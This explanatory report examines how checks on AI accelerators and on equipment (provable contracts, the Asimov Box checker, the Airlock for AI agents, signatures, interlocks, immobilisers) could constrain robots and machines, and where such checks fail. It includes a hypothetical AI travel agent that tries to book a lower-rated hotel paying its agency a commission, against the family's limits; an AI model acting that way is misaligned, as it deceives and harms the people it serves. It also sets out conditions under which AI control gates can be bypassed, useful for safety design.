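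A regulator has the most ways to intervene when the model runs remotely, because every decision passes through somebody's accelerators. The company that runs the model can keep records, refuse a request or cut off a customer. At present, though, refusals are unreliable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when controlling a real robot. A company that relies on refusals would have to test them on robots as well as in conversation.

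Such a service would be hard to spot by its size. One B100 produces 314 answers a second, so it could in principle serve about 85 robots that each need 3.7. The data-centre limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 430 B100s, which could serve some 36,000 robots. Real software would serve fewer, but a fleet of a few hundred robots would still need only a handful of accelerators.

Accelerator controls do not prevent people from using fixed sequences, actions planned by a person, or small policies that are already trained. The share of a machine's potential harm that these methods can cause varies between machines.

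A stamping press closes when its operator pushes two buttons or a sensor detects a new sheet of metal. Relays can run the whole cycle. A factory might use a large model to inspect the finished parts, but the press would keep closing without it, so controls on AI accelerators cannot affect the press itself.

In a chemical reactor, control loops hold the temperature and pressure at targets set by an operator or a stored recipe. A recipe with 30 steps and four targets per step is 120 numbers, which fit in 240 bytes. The difficult planning was done earlier, by whoever worked out the recipe. A rule at the accelerator could have prevented that work if it required a powerful model's help, but not if a chemist could do it unaided or the recipe was already in a textbook.

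A delivery drone can fly between known coordinates without an accelerator, as hobbyists' copters did on 8-bit boards. A computer below the export threshold can find a clear landing place. A person can also mark the spot on a map beforehand or steer the drone by video. Controls might slow the training of better recognition networks, but they can't withdraw the ones developers have already published.

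Accelerator controls have the most effect on general-purpose robots. No fixed sequence of movements can tidy every kitchen, and a person who steers the robot through each movement saves little work. For now, such a robot depends on either a computer close to the export threshold or a data centre far above it, but that dependence is already weakening. The survey lists open models of 2 to 30 billion parameters for robot planning, some with versions that run on small onboard computers. It also describes systems in which a large model writes the program for a skill once, and the robot then runs that program without the model. A robot that has learned to fold shirts this way will still be able to fold them if the data centre is cut off, though it may not be able to learn to fold trousers.

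## Checks built into equipment and where they hold

Rules on accelerators can't stop a robot that already has its shirt-folding program, but a check built into the robot could still block its commands. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a check a provable contract and want one in every sensitive machine. Under their proposal, drones and DNA synthesisers would need a proof before acting.

### A proof before take-off

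Suppose a rule confines a delivery drone to a box of airspace 2 kilometres long, 2 kilometres wide and 100 metres high. A provable contract could enforce it in five steps:

1. The drone's planning software proposes a route, made of straight lines between listed points.
2. The gate stores the rule in a formal language. Here it consists of six limits, one for each face of the box.
3. The software supplies a proof that the route obeys the rule. A straight line between two points inside a box never leaves the box, so the proof only has to show that every listed point is inside.
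4. A checker in tamper-resistant hardware goes through the proof.
5. If every step of the proof is valid, the hardware releases the commands to the motors. Otherwise the drone stays on the ground.

Checking a route with 59 points, as many as the hobbyist's copter followed on its 8-bit board, takes 354 comparisons. Other rules may need proofs that are very hard to find, but checking a finished proof is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a complete proof checker for one mathematical language, written in only 300 lines of Python. Nobody has to trust the software that produced the proof, because even a highly intelligent system can't prove a false statement.

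The checker also has to withstand physical interference. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and a circuit that responds by erasing the cryptographic keys the hardware needs to release a command. They acknowledge that an attacker could use this to disable the machine. A second contract, the "meta-contract", would control changes to the rule, for example by requiring a vote.

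The proof in step 3 covers the planned route, but a real drone drifts in the wind. If the drone never strays more than 2 metres from that route, its engineers can move all six limits inwards by 2 metres, and the proof will also cover the real flight. The checker cannot confirm that 2-metre figure, however, because it depends on how the air and propellers behave.

### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

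Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued more generally in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof of this kind about the physical behaviour of any machine in use today. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its landing software, but had proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

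DNA synthesisers looked even less promising to him. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a prediction. In their proposal, a biosafety board would decide which sequences are acceptable and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesiser would make only signed sequences. The synthesiser would need no knowledge of biology, and the proof would only have to show that it can't make an unsigned sequence.

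This answers the objection about biology, because checking a signature is arithmetic. However, researchers whose work is making new sequences would have to wait for the board. The approach also still depends on one physical claim, that the hardware will detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that it detects every physically possible attack, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proof.

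A bet from a related discussion gives some idea of the difficulty. A sceptic offered up to $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have made a physical lock with a formal proof that it can't be picked. Someone accepted, but later put his own chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

### Measuring the world, or assuming it

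Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026), in *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots*, present a Princeton prototype that relies on measurement instead of the proof used in a provable contract. They named it after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey built-in laws. A language model in the robot writes a sequence of commands meant to help whoever is talking to it. The commands travel over a one-way link to a separate checker, which passes them to the actuators, changes them or drops them. The checker never receives the user's request, so a user can't persuade it to let a command through. The researchers took the idea from nuclear inspections, where the host country supplies one half of some instruments and the inspectors supply the other.

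In the demonstration, a user tells Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to put a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, in a shipping container. If the checker can't tell whether the plan is safe, it can order a test with a scale or a Geiger counter. A 5-centimetre cube weighs about 340 grams in aluminium and 2.4 kilograms in uranium, so weighing it once would identify the metal. The checker orders a test only if the chance that the result changes the decision, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of testing. If it still can't establish that the plan is safe, it discards the commands.

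The presentation reports no success rates. One of the methods it combines produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, which is 90% in the slides' example. The right answer would then be missing one time in ten, which is too often for a check on anything very dangerous. A designer could choose a higher probability, but the robot would then stop more often for tests or help.

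*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) keeps the formal proof and applies it to AI agents that spend money and handle documents. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools, and the agent must attach a proof to every call. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and sets a total limit of €2,000 and a minimum hotel rating of 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but is rated 5. No valid proof exists for that booking, so the Airlock blocks it without having to work out the agent's motives.

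The paper is unusually clear about what such a check guarantees. An agent is compliant if the Airlock's records always satisfy the contract, and safe if the world is as the two parties wanted. The first implies the second only under certain conditions. Write w for the state of the world and s for the records. The central condition, adequacy, is:

ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here ρ(w, s) means that the records correctly describe the world, and C(s) means that they satisfy the contract. Another condition, fidelity, requires the records to stay correct while the tools run. To make the guarantee cover every agent, even a hostile one, Ciliberto and colleagues add isolation, which requires that the agent can affect the world only through calls the Airlock has checked.

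Suppose, for example, that the contract for a heated chemical tank requires the recorded temperature to stay below 90 degrees.

- Fidelity fails if the sensor sticks at 70 while the liquid reaches 110.
- Adequacy fails if the mixture is already dangerous at 85.
- Isolation fails if the agent can switch on the heater without going through the gate.

In each case, every proof could be valid and the tank could still overheat. The theorem also holds only if the checker is sound and the models of what the tools can do are accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but they leave to later work tests of whether people can write good contracts and whether agents can find proofs in time. They mention a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match.

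In software, a sandbox without a network connection can isolate an agent. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that confining the agent doesn't protect against other parties, and that protecting against them requires taking custody of the valuable thing. Their Airlock therefore holds the family's passport. With a machine, the other party may be the owner, who already has custody of it.

### What a gate has to compute

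A gate that accepts commands only from an approved source can check a digital signature. The source makes the signature with a secret key, and the gate checks it with a public key that can't be used to make new ones. *NaCl on 8-Bit AVR Microcontrollers* (Hutter and Schwabe, 2013) reports that verifying one signature took 32,634,713 clock cycles, or about 2 seconds at 16 megahertz, using code optimised for the family of chips that controlled the early ArduPilot drones. A motor loop that runs every millisecond would miss about 2,040 corrections while it waited.

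A message authentication code is much faster. The source and the gate share a secret key, which the source uses to compute a short tag for each message. Hutter and Schwabe's version takes 195 cycles per byte, so a 16-byte command takes about 3,120 cycles, or a fifth of a millisecond. But the gate then contains a key that can produce valid commands, so a careful maker would give every machine a different key.

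| Check on an 8-bit chip | Clock cycles | Time at 16 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a position with six limits | about 100 | 0.006 milliseconds |
| Authenticating a 16-byte command | 3,120 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Condensing a 59-point route before checking its signature | about 440,000 | 28 milliseconds |
| One step in agreeing on a temporary key | 22,791,579 | 1.4 seconds |
| Verifying a signature | 32,634,713 | 2 seconds |

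Given these figures, it is more practical to verify one signature per session or per plan. For a session, the gate spends a few seconds at the start verifying the source's signature and agreeing on a temporary key, then authenticates each message with that key. If a robot receives 3.7 answers a second from a distant model, at 1,400 bytes each, authenticating them would take about 6% of an 8-bit chip's time. For a plan, the gate verifies one signature on the complete route. A long route takes hardly longer to verify than a short one, because the signature method first condenses the message to a fixed length.

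A faster chip would make little difference. A 32-bit microcontroller at 168 megahertz might still take about 10 milliseconds to verify a signature, which is long enough for ten corrections of the motor.

A drone held to an exact signed route can't dodge a tree. The authority could instead sign the six limits of the drone's box and let it fly anywhere inside. The gate would verify that signature once and then compare every new position with the limits, which takes about 100 cycles. This works for rules that engineers can express as a few numbers, such as a maximum temperature or speed. It doesn't help with a kitchen robot holding a knife, because the same arm movement can cut bread or a person.

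Signatures also show only who approved a plan. If the board signs a harmful DNA sequence by mistake, the synthesiser will make it.

An earlier design gives the opposite kind of evidence, about what a machine did with a command. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, added it to a 16-bit microcontroller:

1. A distant verifier sends a random number, the challenge, and asks the chip to run a particular program.
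2. The chip runs the program from its first instruction to its last. A small circuit watches, and clears a one-bit flag if anything interrupts the program or alters the program or its output.
3. The chip computes an authentication code from the program, the output, the flag and the challenge, using a key that ordinary software can't read.
4. The verifier accepts the result only if the code is right and the flag is still set.

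No software on the chip can write to the flag, so the method works even if an attacker has replaced all the ordinary programs. It also needs little extra hardware. The additions, including the part that checks memory, increased the chip's logic by about 16% and its registers by about 6%. Computing the code takes up to 0.9 seconds at 8 megahertz. The largest burden is the 2,341 bytes of memory the method reserves, which is more than the whole working memory of the chip that runs Grbl.

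Researchers tested the proof method on a fire sensor with a buzzer. A valid proof shows that the right program read the sensor's input, or that it sent the buzzer a signal for two seconds. The proof would be the same if the buzzer were broken, so someone still has to confirm that the machine acted. Because the proof arrives after the action, it is better suited to inspecting actions than to blocking them.

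### A gate in a part the owner can replace

Computing is therefore a minor obstacle to building a gate. A more important assumption is that commands can't reach the power stage any other way. Since substitute controllers are usually easy to obtain, a gate inside the controller constrains only the manufacturer and the people who use the machine as sold.

A check that a manufacturer builds into its equipment lasts only as long as the company wants it or the law requires it. DJI, the Chinese maker of most of the world's consumer drones, began building in flight restrictions around airports in 2013 and later extended them to sites such as prisons and power plants. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks for American users with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. DJI said that responsibility belonged with the operator, and American law had never required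 the blocks. Brendan Schulman, the company's former head of policy, warned that the change could matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

The maker of those drones withdrew the gate with an update, so nobody had to defeat it. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contract is meant to prevent this by not letting the maker change the rule alone. But a government would first have to require such contracts, and makers elsewhere could still sell drones without them.

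### Locks, materials and performance limits

Permissive action links are the best-known locks that an owner can't easily remove. The United States began fitting them to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, partly because it worried about weapons stationed in allied countries. A weapon with such a link can't be armed without the right code. According to public accounts, later versions lie deep inside the weapon and disable it after too many wrong attempts. One designer described bypassing a link as extremely difficult, but the details are secret, so outsiders can't judge how strong the links are.

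The security of a code lock depends as much on the people who manage the codes as on the lock. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros for 15 years. The US Air Force has denied the claim.

The lock is strong because the weapon is intricate and its designers could make the lock part of how it works. A pump is much simpler. It turns when it receives current, so a lock can only withhold the current, which is available from other sources. A modern car engine is somewhere between the two, because it runs well only with thousands of stored settings that its maker has worked out by experiment. Locking those settings makes a replacement controller much harder to produce, but it protects performance better than it prevents harm, since a machine can be dangerous while running badly.

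Governments can also control the material that a machine needs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track enriched uranium and plutonium, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare and limit certain chemicals. These controls work the same way whatever is controlling the machine. They are practical for materials that are rare or have few legitimate users, but not for common ones such as the diesel in a truck.

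Export lists take a third approach and classify machines by what they can physically do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, lists milling machines that can coordinate five or more axes at once, and many that can position a tool to within 6 micrometres. It also lists some frequency changers, the power stages that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its supply, because centrifuges for enriching uranium need high-quality ones. The listing covers frequency changers that work at 600 hertz or more, control the frequency to better than 0.2% and supply at least 40 volt-amperes, about what an old light bulb used.

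None of these criteria mentions the processor, so changing the chip doesn't take a machine off the list. The rules also cover codes and programs that would release the full performance of a frequency changer its maker has limited in software, which suggests that the governments concerned didn't expect a software limit to be enough by itself.

Several Japanese machine-tool makers fit precision machines with a sensor that locks the machine if somebody moves it, until the maker approves the new location. This lock has a good chance of working, because few firms can supply a substitute controller that is accurate enough. False paperwork can still get a listed machine past export controls, as it did when the Soviet Union bought from Toshiba Machine.

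### The switch in the door

The simplest checks do no computing. In a microwave oven, switches in the door interrupt the power when it opens, so no command from the oven's microcontroller can produce microwaves while the door is open. American rules require at least two such interlocks, with at least one out of reach of fingers and long objects, and a means of detecting when they fail. If two interlocks each failed independently once in 10,000 openings, both would fail together once in 100 million. The real rate is higher because a bent door could affect both, but an engineer can examine the whole arrangement in an afternoon.

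The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada, is a well-documented case of what can happen when software replaces interlocks. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it used an electron beam roughly 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment and placed a metal target in its path. Without the target, the stronger beam could kill the patient. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on a program in a small computer.

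Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, described two software faults:

- If an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the machine could end up with a mixture of settings from both modes.
- During set-up, the program added 1 to a one-byte number on every pass, and checked the position of the equipment only if the number wasn't zero. On every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

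The first fault also existed in the Therac-20. Students learning to use that machine at the University of Chicago triggered the fault repeatedly, but the interlocks and fuses shut the machine down and nobody was hurt. This is strong evidence that interlocks work, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared the fault but differed in their protection. The manufacturer later added hardware protection to the Therac-25.

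An interlock blocks only the conditions its designer foresaw. The Therac-20's interlocks, for example, would have allowed an ordinary X-ray treatment of the wrong patient. Interlocks also protect people much better from mistakes than from an owner determined to remove them.

### Most people buy finished machines

Controllers can be replaced, but defenders of equipment gates reasonably argue that an imperfect gate can still be worth having. Most people buy finished equipment and never open it, so a gate that takes skill and effort to remove will stop nearly all of them.

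The car immobiliser is an equipment gate whose effect has been studied. It lets the engine start only after a chip in the key gives the right coded reply. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that immobilisers roughly halved car theft in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Many thieves lacked the skill to get past an immobiliser, though skilled ones still could.

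Data from the United States support the same conclusion. By 2015, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models there, compared with 96% of other makers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body. Few people took advantage of this until videos about it spread online in 2021. Theft claims for the vulnerable cars then rose more than tenfold in about three years, as many more people learned how to steal them. A published method can just as suddenly reduce the effort needed to defeat a built-in check on other equipment, so the check may not stay effective for the life of the machine.

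A gate's value also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 owners of a machine would misuse it, and a gate stops 95% of them. If each would do a small, separate harm, such as flying a drone over a prison, the gate cuts the total harm by 95%.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Without the gate, at least one disaster is almost certain. If the gate leaves only 50 people, the probability falls to about 40%. But the people who get past a gate are probably more skilled and determined than the rest. If each of the 50 has a 5% chance, the probability is about 92%. The same gate could therefore be worth fitting to a hobby drone but far too weak for a machine that can kill thousands of people in a single use.
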